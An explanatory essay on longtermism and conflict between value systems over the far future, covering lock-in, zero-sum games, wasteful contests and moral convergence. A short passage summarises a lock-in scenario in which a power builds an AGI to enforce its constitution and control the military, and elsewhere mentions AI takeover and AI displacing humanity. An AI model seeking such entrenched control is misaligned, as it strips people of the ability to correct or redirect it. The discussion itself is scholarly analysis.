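# When One Actor's Best Future Competes with Another's: Conflict between Value Systems over the Long-Run Future

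## What does it mean to compete over the long-run future?

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should give serious weight to how the very distant future goes. Longtermists do not all want the same future. Suppose one wants wild nature to continue without human interference for as long as the Earth can support life. Another wants to end the suffering of individual wild animals, many of which die young from hunger, cold, parasites or predators. (Writers on bargaining use the same pair as an example, calling them deep ecologists and animal welfarists.) Each can get part of what they want, but they cannot both get all of it, because hunger and predation are part of the wild nature that the first wants to preserve.

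Conflict between value systems over a few decades is ordinary politics, such as arguments about wolves and national parks. The problem is different if one side's victory could last for a million years.

A value system is the ranking that a person, group or other agent gives to possible futures, including how strongly it prefers some to others. The strength of these preferences matters because people can only choose between gambles over futures. To choose between a safe, middling future and a risky, excellent one, you need to know how much better the excellent one is.

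The best future (or optimal future) of a value system is the achievable future it ranks highest. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar idea, the "best feasible future", which is the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. MacAskill adds that his argument does not need objective facts about value, though the definition seems to assume a single scale of better and worse. Someone who doesn't believe in such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. On that reading, two people may have different best futures.

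A trajectory is the path that civilisation takes over the long run, described by how its value or main features change over time. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested picturing it as a collection of graphs, in a passage that appears in the EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry. Each graph plots something that matters, such as wealth, happiness, technology or how well things are going overall, against time. In the narrow sense, a trajectory change is a lasting change in how the long run goes, leaving aside whether there will be one. Beckstead used the term more broadly. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some comparably permanent ruin) as an extreme trajectory change, and the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin as a small one. The narrow sense is better suited to studying conflict, since people may agree about survival and still fight over what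 comes after it.

### The area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's future as a curve on a graph. Time runs from today, t = 0, to the end of humanity's future, t = τ. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value of humanity at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height, v̄, multiplied by its duration, τ. The value of changing the trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one.

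This picture assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that adding it makes sense, and that each bit of value has a date, so that the total is the sum of what every moment contributes. Someone who cares about the average wellbeing of all the people who will ever live cannot use it. It also does not cover parts of morality that have nothing to do with value, such as rules that one may never break.

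Ord works out what four idealised changes would be worth, writing δ for a small shift and γ for a factor slightly above 1.

| Change | What happens to the curve | Effect on the value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens earlier, by δt years | About (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt if the end date stays put; about −v(0) × δt if the end comes earlier too |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster for good, by a factor γ | About (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ if the end date stays put; −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ if the end comes earlier too |
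| Gain | The curve rises by a fixed amount, δv, at every moment | δv × τ |
| Enhancement | Every moment improves by the same proportion, γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |

An advancement shifts the curve to the left, which skips a thin slice at the start worth about v(0) × δt. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as an asteroid, the shift also adds a slice at the end worth about v(τ) × δt. If a dangerous technology sets the end date and arrives early along with everything else, no slice is added and the future gets shorter. The length of the future is not a factor in either formula, whereas the value of a gain or an enhancement grows with every extra century. Raising the chance of surviving the near term behaves like an enhancement. Going from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125.

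A change counts as a gain or an enhancement only if it would not have come about anyway. If a scientist makes a discovery that somebody else would have made thirty years later, the curve is higher for thirty years and then returns to where it would have been. Ord thinks the best candidates for a permanent effect are saving something irreplaceable and improving humanity's guiding values before they become fixed.

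### The same events, different curves

Ord notes that the meaning of the curve's height depends on one's theory of value. He draws one curve at a time, but two parties with different value systems need separate curves, even if they agree about every future event.

Ord's examples of gains include a permanent improvement in the wellbeing of animals (which requires extending the curve to cover more than humanity) and, for people who value ecosystems in proportion to how long they last, the saving of an ecosystem. These gains can conflict. A programme that ended predation across a whole continent would be a gain on a welfarist's graph and a loss on a preservationist's. Suppose it adds 3 units a year to the welfarist's graph, subtracts 2 a year from the preservationist's, and lasts for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. The welfarist counts a gain of 3 million units and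 the preservationist counts a loss of 2 million. We can't combine these into a net gain of 1 million, because the two graphs use different units and provide no exchange rate between them.

The disagreement also extends to changes that look neutral, such as an advancement with a fixed end date. Anybody who expects the last age of civilisation to be far better than the present wants progress sooner, while someone who expects it to be worse, perhaps because it will have no wilderness, puts v(τ) below v(0) and should want delay. If someone gives animal suffering so much weight that her curve is below zero today, then even an advancement that only brings the end nearer is an improvement by her values.

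### Why anyone thinks the long run can be steered

Competition over the long-run future would matter little if nobody could move the curves for long, and most actions have no effects that anyone could have predicted a few centuries ahead. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call this worry the washing-out hypothesis. The expected difference between two actions may shrink so fast over time that their near-term effects matter most.

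They accept that this is true of some decisions, and they describe what an exception would look like. History can be pictured as a path through the possible states of the world. Some regions of these states are persistent, meaning that once the world enters one, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. If at least two such regions differ greatly in value, and the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one, then someone who can shift the odds today will have an effect that does not fade quickly. Extinction is one such region, and they argue that a civilisation controlled by an artificial superintelligence with stable goals would be another. Parties with different value systems face an added difficulty, since the region one party considers better may be the one the other considers worse.

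Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth essay in MacAskill's series, sets out how such regions might arise. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. History so far offers few obvious examples, and MacAskill concedes that it has been in constant flux, but he argues that the causes of this flux may stop. Rulers die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind drift. Inventions, foreign rivals and natural disasters bring further change. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that people now living will see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and that the burst of technology after it could remove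 most of these causes of change within years or decades.

The most detailed case comes from an earlier study, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In it, a dominant power writes a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It puts the police and the army under the AGI's control, or builds every military robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions still have the same goal. Values could also be locked in without a world ruler. People might live indefinitely, design their successors' preferences, or edit their own convictions so that no evidence could change them. And if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them.

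These are all forms of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Change may still be possible. For example, a dictator could be free to give up his power at any time in the next million years and never want to, and MacAskill treats such cases as central. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore define lock-in by what an observer could predict. It has happened when there was real uncertainty about how some feature of the world would turn out in the long run, and now only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability. Lock-in can also happen in stages. A government that is secure for ten years may use them to make itself secure for twenty more, and use those twenty to secure the next forty.

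MacAskill says he is not confident about how likely any of this is, but he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. These are considered guesses about unprecedented events, and they depend heavily on AGI arriving and technology then advancing very fast.

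Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* argues that nobody can be justified in believing that an action available now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. One reason is that if an action has any chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, a finite benefit makes no difference to the total. Another is that we know too little about effects that distant. Even a nuclear war, he suggests, might frighten the survivors into being more careful for ten thousand years, and he sees no sound way to weigh that possibility against the more obvious one that the war would make the long-run future worse.

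For a gift of money today to matter in a billion years, a chain of events has to hold through every century in between. If the chain has a 50 percent chance of breaking each century, the probability that it never breaks is below one in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel also considers a more favorable case, in which good values are locked in and the risk of losing them is only 1 percent every million years. After a billion years, the chance that they are still in place is about 0.004 percent.

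That last calculation is less damaging than it looks. At the same rate of loss, the values have a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years and about a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred million, so people could live under someone else's idea of the good for a very long time. The even-odds version assumes that settled orders will keep breaking up every few centuries, which MacAskill disputes. The case for competing therefore depends largely on the chance per century that an established order breaks up, and on whether advanced technology could push that chance close to zero. Schwitzgebel doubts that it could. He thinks creative and intelligent descendants would be hard to bind forever, and that a system too rigid to adapt might be the first to perish. Nobody has direct evidence about such a system, so his doubt remains unresolved. But he allows that some present actions may have a stable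 good or bad balance of effects a thousand years from now, which would be enough to give some actors a reason to compete.

David Thorstad takes a milder position in *The scope of longtermism*. He grants that a longtermist cause can be a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause, but argues that the case for longtermism is much weaker for other kinds of decisions.

Other sceptics make an exception for extinction, arguing that an empty world stays empty. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this exception is narrower than it seems. If AI systems displaced humanity, there would still be a civilisation, started by humans, and someone who calls this a long-run catastrophe has to judge the new civilisation worse than the one it replaced. Anyone who makes that judgement accepts at least one lasting difference in the quality of the future.

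### Values, interests and facts

Some disagreements about the distant future are between people who share the same values. Suppose two people care only about reducing the suffering of wild animals. One wants to give deer contraceptives. The other expects that fewer deer would mean more of some smaller animal with a worse life. They rank the possible futures identically but disagree about which action leads to which future, so enough good ecological research would settle the matter.

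A conflict of interests is a different kind of conflict. MacAskill and Assadi mention people who each want to be the richest person in the world. They have the same idea of success, but only one of them can achieve it. Their rankings differ because each puts a different name at the top, but the rankings would match if the names were swapped. The same is true of two governments that would run the world under the same constitution but each insist on being the one to run it.

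The preservationist and the welfarist have a conflict of values, because they would still disagree if they accepted the same ecological facts and traded places. The preservationist would still want the wolves, and the welfarist would still object to what the wolves do to the deer.

Actual disputes tend to have several sources. One possible turning point in the Forethought essay is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence. Officials of the two countries might disagree about it because each wants their own country to dominate, because they rank liberty and order differently, or because they make different forecasts of what either government would do with so much power. Better forecasting would help with the last of these disagreements, but not with the rivalry over which country dominates.

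A description of the future can also easily hide the conflict. MacAskill and Assadi sketch a "common-sense utopia" in which Earth is "an untrammelled natural paradise" and there is minimal suffering among nonhuman animals. Whether a real planet could have both is partly a factual question about whether ecosystems can survive without the processes that make animals suffer. It is also a question of value, because preservationists may not want a wilderness that someone manages for the comfort of its animals.

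When does making one party's best future more likely make another's less likely, and when can it benefit both? What should people who try to shape the long run do or avoid in each case?

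## When does making one's own best future likelier harm others?

The probabilities of all possible futures add up to one, so an actor who makes their own best future more likely must make some other future less likely. Whether that harms anyone else depends on which future becomes less likely.

Call A's best future A∗, and let X be the future that becomes less likely. If A moves an amount of probability d from X to A∗, the expected value of the future changes for another party, B, by

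d × (u_B(A∗) − u_B(X)),

where u_B stands for the value that B gives to a future. B loses if B prefers X to A∗, and gains if B prefers A∗ to X. A∗ can be a poor future by B's standards and still be an improvement on X.

Suppose welfarists raise the chance that people will one day manage the wild so that no animal starves or gets eaten. If that probability comes from a future of untouched wilderness, preservationists lose. But it might come from a future in which developers have paved over every forest. A preservationist can dislike a forest without wolves and still prefer it to a car park, in which case the welfarists have done her a favour. (They may not be keen to do it, since a car park contains no starving deer.)

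People rarely know which future they are displacing. If the probability added to A∗ comes from several futures, their average value to B, weighted by how much probability each loses, replaces u_B(X). An effort that lowers the probability of every other future by the same proportion therefore harms B only if A∗ is worse, by B's values, than the probability-weighted average of those futures.

### A worked example

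The numbers in this example are invented. There are two parties and three possible futures. In one of them, the empty future, nothing that either party values exists.

| Future | Probability | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's best future | 0.3 | 100 | 20 |
| B's best future | 0.3 | 20 | 100 |
| Empty future | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The values 0 and 100 only set each party's scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. The 20 means that A would be indifferent between B's best future for certain and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of A's own best future and an 80 percent chance of emptiness. At the start, the expected value of the future is 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 36 for each party.

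Suppose A now has enough resources to move 0.1 of probability from one future to another. A could move it from B's best future to its own. A then gains 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8, and B loses 8. This is an example of raising one's share, which means acting so that more of the future follows one's own values rather than someone else's. A could instead take the 0.1 from the empty future and split it equally between the two parties' best futures. Each party then gains 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 6. This is an example of raising the total, or growing the pie, which means acting so that more of the future is valuable to many value systems.

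If B has the same two options and each party picks one, these are the results, with A's expected value first:

| | B raises the total | B raises its share |
|---|---|---|
| **A raises the total** | 48, 48 | 34, 50 |
| **A raises its share** | 50, 34 | 36, 36 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 points by raising its share instead of the total, and the same is true of B. If both raise their shares, their efforts cancel out and each still has 36. If both raise the total, each has 48, and the chance of an empty future falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has an option that is better for them whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both take it. Here, a party that switches from raising the total to raising its share gains only 2 points, while the other loses 14.

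*Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who writes that people with different values can each use their resources to increase the total or their own part of it, and that all of them would much prefer a world in which everyone increased the total. In the table, this is the comparison between 48 and 36. A reader objects in a comment that the people who get ahead in practice persuade everyone else to grow the pie while they arrange to take it. That outcome, with 50 for one side and 34 for the other, is consistent with Christiano's claim. The reader also mentions arrangements that make the grab harder, such as free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the programmers who helped to build it. These arrangements remove one of the options in the table. It is harder to decide whether to cooperate without such protection.

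A would prefer a third option to either of these two. Suppose A built a self-sufficient refuge and filled it only with people who shared A's values. If this moved a probability of 0.1 from the empty future to A's best future, A would gain 10 points. B would gain 2, even if it resented the refuge, because it values A's best future at 20 and the empty one at 0. If B valued A's best future at −20, B would lose 2 points.

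### How much the parties dislike each other's futures

The example becomes more general if each party values the other's best future at x instead of 20. A party that raises its own share then gains 0.1 × (100 − x), and the other party loses the same amount. Raising the total gives each party 0.05 × (100 + x).

For there to be a dilemma, each party must gain more by raising its own share than by raising the total, so 0.1 × (100 − x) > 0.05 × (100 + x), or x < 33⅓. Both parties must also do better when both raise the total than when both raise their shares. Since their attempts to raise their shares cancel out, this requires only that 0.1 × (100 + x) > 0, or x > −100. The dilemma therefore holds when −100 < x < 33⅓.

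If x is above 33⅓, each party gains more by raising the total than by raising its own share, so each has a selfish reason to do what is good for both. At x = 50, for instance, raising the total brings a party 7.5, while raising its share brings 5.

If x is below −100, each party dislikes the other's best future more than it likes its own, relative to the empty future. Both would therefore prefer the empty future to an even chance of either party's best future. Each party still raises its share, but they no longer face a dilemma, because shifting probability away from the empty future would make both worse off.

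When x is between −100 and 0, each party would rather have an empty future than the other's best one, yet both would gain if they worked together to prevent emptiness. At x = −50, raising the total is worth 2.5 to each party, since each has an even chance of its values prevailing. Raising one's share is worth 15, so the temptation to do that is much stronger than before.

These thresholds assume that the same effort takes as much probability from the rival's future as from the empty one, which may well be false. With x back at 20, taking 0.1 of probability from the rival's future is worth 8 to a party. If the same effort could take more than about 0.133 from the empty future, raising the total would be worth more than 8 to each party, and the dilemma would disappear. So a party's best choice depends on practical facts, such as how easy it is to reduce the risk of extinction, as well as on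 how much it dislikes its rival's future.

It also depends on whose best future becomes likelier when emptiness becomes less likely. Suppose that 80 percent of any probability taken from emptiness goes to A's best future and 20 percent to B's. Raising the total by 0.1 is worth 8.4 to A and 3.6 to B, while raising its own share is still worth 8 to each. A, the stronger party, therefore has a selfish reason to protect the future in general, while B has a selfish reason to fight for a larger share. If A asks B to set the conflict aside for the sake of survival, B may reasonably notice that A would benefit most.

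### What "zero-sum" means

A choice is zero-sum if, on some fixed scaling of each side's utility, every gain to one side is an equal loss to the other. One such scaling is enough because a utility scale measures how strongly a party prefers some futures to others, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 10, or adding 50 to each, changes none of A's choices.

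For this reason, Abram Demski, in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, prefers to define the idea with a graph. Each possible outcome is a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The choice is zero-sum if all the points lie on a single downward-sloping straight line. Changing A's unit of utility makes the line steeper or shallower, and changing A's zero moves it sideways, but the line stays straight and still slopes downwards. The definition therefore doesn't require knowing whether a unit of utility means as much to A as it does to B.

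Demski's example is matching pennies. Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails". Alice wins if their calls match, and Bob wins if they don't. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. If Alice's payoffs are multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but the game is the same and still zero-sum.

The same goes for the programme to end predation that gave the welfarist 3 million units and cost the preservationist 2 million. If the only choice is whether to have the programme, there are just two outcomes, and two points always lie on a straight line. The line slopes downwards because the parties rank the outcomes in opposite orders. If the welfarist's gain is measured in units one and a half times as large, it becomes 2 million, which equals the preservationist's loss, so the choice is zero-sum.

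We can add one person's monetary gain to another's loss because both are in the same unit. In an example from *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* (2026), one person gains $5 and another loses $2. The total is a gain of $3, but the second person is still worse off.

In the three-outcome example, the points (100, 20), (20, 100) and (0, 0) form a triangle, so the choice is not zero-sum. If the chance of an empty future is fixed, the parties can only take probability from each other. They then move along a single line, and that narrower choice is zero-sum. A commenter on Demski's post suggests calling games mixed-motive when they are neither completely adversarial nor completely cooperative. Many real conflicts are of this type, since even two countries at war may both prefer a draw to mutual annihilation.

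If each party values the other's best future at −100 instead of 20, the triangle collapses into a straight line and the whole choice becomes zero-sum. At this lower limit of the dilemma, preventing an empty future is worth nothing on balance to either side.

When there are more than two outcomes, two parties can rank them in opposite orders without the choice being zero-sum. Suppose the example also includes a mixed future in which each party gets much of what it wants, and both value it at 70. A ranks its own best future first, the mixed one second and B's best future last, while B ranks them in reverse. But both prefer the mixed future to a coin toss between their best futures, which is worth only 60 to each. Both sides can therefore gain by dividing resources.

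Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove the general result in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. They call a two-player game adversarial if, for any two outcomes, one player finds the first at least as good as the second exactly when the other player finds it at least as bad. If players can choose gambles and judge them by expected utility, a game is adversarial if and only if changing the unit and zero point of the payoffs makes them sum to zero. The condition must hold for gambles as well as plain outcomes, and Khan and colleagues point out that a game can meet it for plain outcomes but fail it once gambles are allowed. Game theorists have relied on this theorem since the 1950s, but complete proofs are much more recent.

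In everyday speech, people often call something zero-sum when it only moves resources around, as in Demski's examples of theft and elections. An election distributes a fixed amount of power, but the winner may use it in ways that leave almost everybody better or worse off. A commenter suggests saying what a thing is zero-sum *in*, which for an election is power. By the same standard, competition over the long-run future is always zero-sum in probability, but zero-sum in value only under the much stricter condition above.

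Schubert argues in *Positive sum-bias* that people sometimes see conflict where there is room for mutual gain, and sometimes see room for mutual gain where there is conflict. He adds that good institutions depend on a realistic picture of each situation, so simply encouraging people to think in less zero-sum terms would be a mistake.

Experience may not correct mistaken zero-sum thinking either. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) compare two kinds of agents. The first treat every game as zero-sum and therefore choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. The second play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. They find that neither kind does better in general.

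In the three-outcome example, a pessimist makes the same choice as a calculating egoist. It raises its share because the worst result of doing so is 36, whereas the worst result of raising the total is 34. A party that wrongly believes its rival's future is worth −100 loses nothing by the mistake as long as the true figure is below 33⅓. If the true figure is 50, the party loses 2.5 points and its rival loses 12.5.

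### Contests that waste the prize

Whether an interaction is negative-sum depends on what one compares it with. A comment on Demski's post gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. If they would otherwise have split the bar, the match is zero-sum, because it only changes who gets what. It is positive-sum if neither would otherwise have had any candy, and negative-sum if each would have had a whole bar.

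For a contest over the future, one natural comparison is with a world in which neither side spends anything on fighting. Economists often model such a contest with a rule that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. If A spends a and B spends b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). A's expected profit is

V × a/(a + b) − a.

Spending one more unit raises A's expected winnings by about V × b/(a + b)², and A keeps spending until this gain falls to 1, the amount of the extra unit itself. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so b = a and the condition becomes V/(4a) = 1. Each therefore spends V/4.

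Together the two sides have spent half the value of the prize, V, and each still has an even chance of winning. They would have had the same chance if both had spent half as much, but a side that cut back alone would be less likely to win. If both were spending V/8, one more unit of spending would raise a side's expected winnings by about 2 units, so each would want to spend more. The contest is not zero-sum, because both sides would be better off if both spent less.

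*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) analyses the model for any number of equal rivals, both when one winner takes the whole prize and when the rivals divide it in proportion to what they spend. If the value of the prize is proportional to its size, n rivals together use up (n − 1)/n of it, so two rivals waste half and five waste 80 percent.

In the three-outcome example, suppose the chance of an empty future is fixed at 0.4 and the parties fight over the remaining 0.6. Winning instead of losing is worth 80 to each, so the prize is 0.6 × 80 = 48. If effort can be measured on the same scale as the futures, each party spends 12 and ends up with 24 instead of 36. If the fight also raised the chance of an empty future by 0.1, as a war might, each would lose another 6. Parties with more similar values would waste less effort. If each valued the other's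 best future at 60, the prize would be 24 and each would spend 6.

The simple model does not account for the fact that nobody today could spend a quarter of the value of a prize as large as the long-run future. If two equally rich parties each own less than V/4, the formula implies that both spend everything they have, because even the last unit spent brings in more than one unit of value. Their spending would then leave the odds unchanged.

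Real lobbyists usually spend very little compared with what is at stake, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues suggest that if each additional part of the prize matters less than the one before, contestants may spend more than a small prize is worth but only a small fraction of the value of a large one. This would explain the lobbyists' low spending and also fit laboratory experiments, in which people often overspend on modest prizes. By the same logic, actors whose values would be nearly satisfied by one well-run planet have little reason to fight hard for a galaxy, while actors who value a second galaxy as much as the first do have reason to.

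In the model, everything the contestants spend is lost, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of competition. Rival research groups, for example, may produce useful knowledge whichever side wins. The estimate of waste fits best when the efforts merely cancel out, as when two advertising campaigns leave opinion unchanged.

### Opposed on one dimension, agreed on another

So far, we have given each future a single value for each party. But a future has many features, and two parties may disagree sharply about one of them and agree about the rest.

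Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, represents a value system as a vector, a list of weights with one for each thing that somebody might care about. In his example, the weights are for happiness, knowledge, complexity and the number of paperclips. A hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about happiness, has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Somebody with broader interests might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). Tomasik scales each vector to length 1.

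A change's value to someone is the sum of its parts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Suppose a change adds 2 units of happiness, removes 1 of knowledge, and adds 1 of complexity and 4 of paperclips. The utilitarian values it at 2. The other person values it at 0.94 × 2 − 0.19 × 1 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.97. They value this change almost equally, even though their weights differ.

The same arithmetic, called the dot product, shows how far two value systems conflict. Among changes of a given size, the one A wants most points in the direction of A's vector, and its value to B is the dot product of the two vectors. For Tomasik's pair this is 0.94, so the change the utilitarian wants most is also very good for the other person. If the dot product is negative, A's favourite change harms B. It reaches −1 only if the vectors point in opposite directions, and then every change is zero-sum.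 At any value above −1, both parties would welcome some change, such as one that points halfway between their vectors.

Two agents can be in a fully zero-sum conflict over resources even if their values are not opposed at all. Tomasik imagines one agent that cares only about making paperclips and another that cares only about making staples. Neither likes or dislikes what the other makes, so the dot product of their value vectors is 0. But if they share a fixed supply of steel, each paperclip means fewer staples. If each agent values its product in strict proportion to the amount, the contest over the steel is zero-sum. Tomasik notes that such an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. More steel would make both agents better off.

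The preservationist's and the welfarist's values themselves conflict, but only along one dimension. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each additional unit of unmanaged wilderness is worth +2 to the preservationist and −3 to the welfarist. Clearing a unit of lead shot, which poisons birds, from the wetlands is worth +1 to the preservationist and +3 to the welfarist. A plan that adds one unit of wilderness and clears two units of lead is then worth 4 to the preservationist and 3 to the welfarist. The welfarist accepts the added wilderness because clearing the lead, which they both want, more than makes up for it. Tomasik illustrates this kind of deal with a graph of two value systems that conflict along the horizontal axis and agree along the vertical one.

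Tomasik links the model to an earlier idea from the economist Robin Hanson. *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) describes current policy as a single point in a space of all possible policies, which has thousands or millions of dimensions. Most political argument concerns only a few of these, such as the overall level of taxation or the amount of regulation. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension accounts for 85 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He thinks this reflects how people form coalitions, and that many neglected dimensions matter a great deal for human welfare.

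Hanson compares the main disputes to ropes in a tug-of-war. Most people choose an end and pull, which shows the people around them whose side they are on. But one more person can hardly move the rope, and has little reason to think she knows better than everyone else which way it should go. Hanson advises anyone who actually wants to improve policy to pull the rope sideways. Few people will pull back, and since few have considered the sideways directions, improvements that nobody has noticed are more likely there. On taxes, for instance, he suggests leaving the overall rate and the share paid by the rich as they are and asking what else to tax, such as leisure, height or beauty.

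The height tax also shows a weakness in the advice. Tall people would lose from it, and if they haven't objected yet, this may be because nobody has seriously proposed it, not because they agree. Hanson's dimensions are policies, whereas Tomasik's main model is about what people value, and a policy unrelated to the usual party disputes can still make somebody worse off by her own values. Hanson himself warns of a different problem, which is that both sides will try to interpret a sideways proposal as a position in the main dispute, and may suspect its author of disloyalty if they can't.

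Tomasik acknowledges limits to the vector model too. It assumes that value is a simple weighted sum, so it cannot represent someone who dislikes risk, or someone who wants wilderness only if the water in it is clean. Finding a dimension of agreement also doesn't settle how much that dimension matters. Even if the preservationist and the welfarist cleared the lead from every wetland, they would still have to decide what to do about the wolves.

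## Would different value systems want the same future after reflection?

When one side achieves its best future, the other side's loss depends on how much it values that future. In the three-outcome example, each party had a selfish reason to raise the total once it valued the other's best future more than a third as much as its own.

Most people have never thought hard about what the best future would be. They might like each other's ideals more after reflection, meaning extended, well-informed thinking that may change their values. The conflict would disappear if reflection led everyone to the same values. If some differences remained, the conflict would depend on how much each side would lose if the other's preferred future came about, and even a small difference can lead to a large loss. For example, two people might agree about everything except whether a computer can feel pleasure.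 If one of them fills the galaxy with computers they consider happy, the other will believe it contains no conscious beings.

### Shared priorities and the fork

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting full agreement. They ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. By caring, they mean wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would want to help the poor regardless of what she learned about the good doesn't have this motivation.

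People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement is little evidence of what people ultimately want, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Their main example is a disagreement about wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains good conscious experiences and lacks bad ones, while preference-satisfactionists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants.

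A hedonist and a preference-satisfactionist would both cure a gardener's arthritis, the hedonist because it hurts and the preference-satisfactionist because she wants to dig. Both would also be glad to see her have more money and a longer life. But these improvements eventually run out, and an advanced civilisation could go on to redesign the gardener herself. The hedonist may notice that gardening involves some frustration, and that a mind could have the pleasure without the gardening. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a life designed for more and more pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left in it. The preference-satisfactionist would instead design a being with many strong wishes that actually come true, though its experiences might be unremarkable.

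Some invented scores show the pattern.

| Life | Score for pleasure | Score for satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener with arthritis | 10 | 10 |
| Gardener after the cure | 20 | 20 |
| Life designed for pleasure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Life designed for satisfied preferences | 60 | 1,000 |

The cure doubles both scores. After the redesign, each party's ideal life scores, by the other party's measure, at most 6 percent of what the other party's own ideal would. For the preference-satisfactionist, the life of bliss is even worse than the one with arthritis. The example assumes that no available life scores high on both counts. If engineers could build one that scored 900 on each, the two parties would have little left to disagree about. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such hybrids may exist, but expect them to be rare when each side's best use of resources is something very specific.

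Their next reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres can end up at most 20 metres apart. If they each walk 100 miles in directions one degree apart, they end up about 1.75 miles apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to one place. If both were looking for the same summit, walking further could bring them together. A large part of the dispute is whether moral reflection has a similar common destination.

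Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that outward conformity can change what people believe. This also means that people who no longer had to trade with their neighbours, or fear them, might come to hold different values from them.

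Two parties can sincerely agree on many improvements to the world and still want different futures, so long cooperation is weak evidence that they share the same final goal. Suppose a preservationist and a welfarist each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with clearing lead shot from wetlands, then stopping poachers, then preventing oil spills. The two could work together for a century before they reached an item they disagreed on, such as whether wolves should continue to hunt. Either choice would then rule out one party's best future.

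MacAskill points out that people with many different moral outlooks see a catastrophe in the present world, but they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, sexual conservatives to falling marriage and birth rates, socialists to alienated workers, and cosmopolitans to borders that keep poor people poor.

A more hopeful argument starts from moral progress. According to the World Values Survey, a long-running opinion survey in many countries, societies that industrialise tend to move from traditional towards secular values, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several explanations for this shift that would not apply in the far future. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may suit economies that depend on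 educated workers, an advantage that would disappear if machines did the work. Or countries may gain more from trade when they resemble each other.

Whether the change counts as progress also depends on who is judging. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, might regret that families became smaller. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people. Much past progress also came from victims who organised and protested, which chickens cannot do, and neither could future digital minds designed never to complain.

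### Why a small difference might cost so much

Differences in ideals would matter less if each party considered the other's future nearly as good as its own. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They call these views fussy, and call a view easygoing if a wide range of futures comes close. A "mostly-great" future is one with more than half the value of the best feasible future, where extinction counts as zero. As a rough test, a view is fussy if a future that is mostly-great by its standards has less than a 1 percent chance of arising when people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes.

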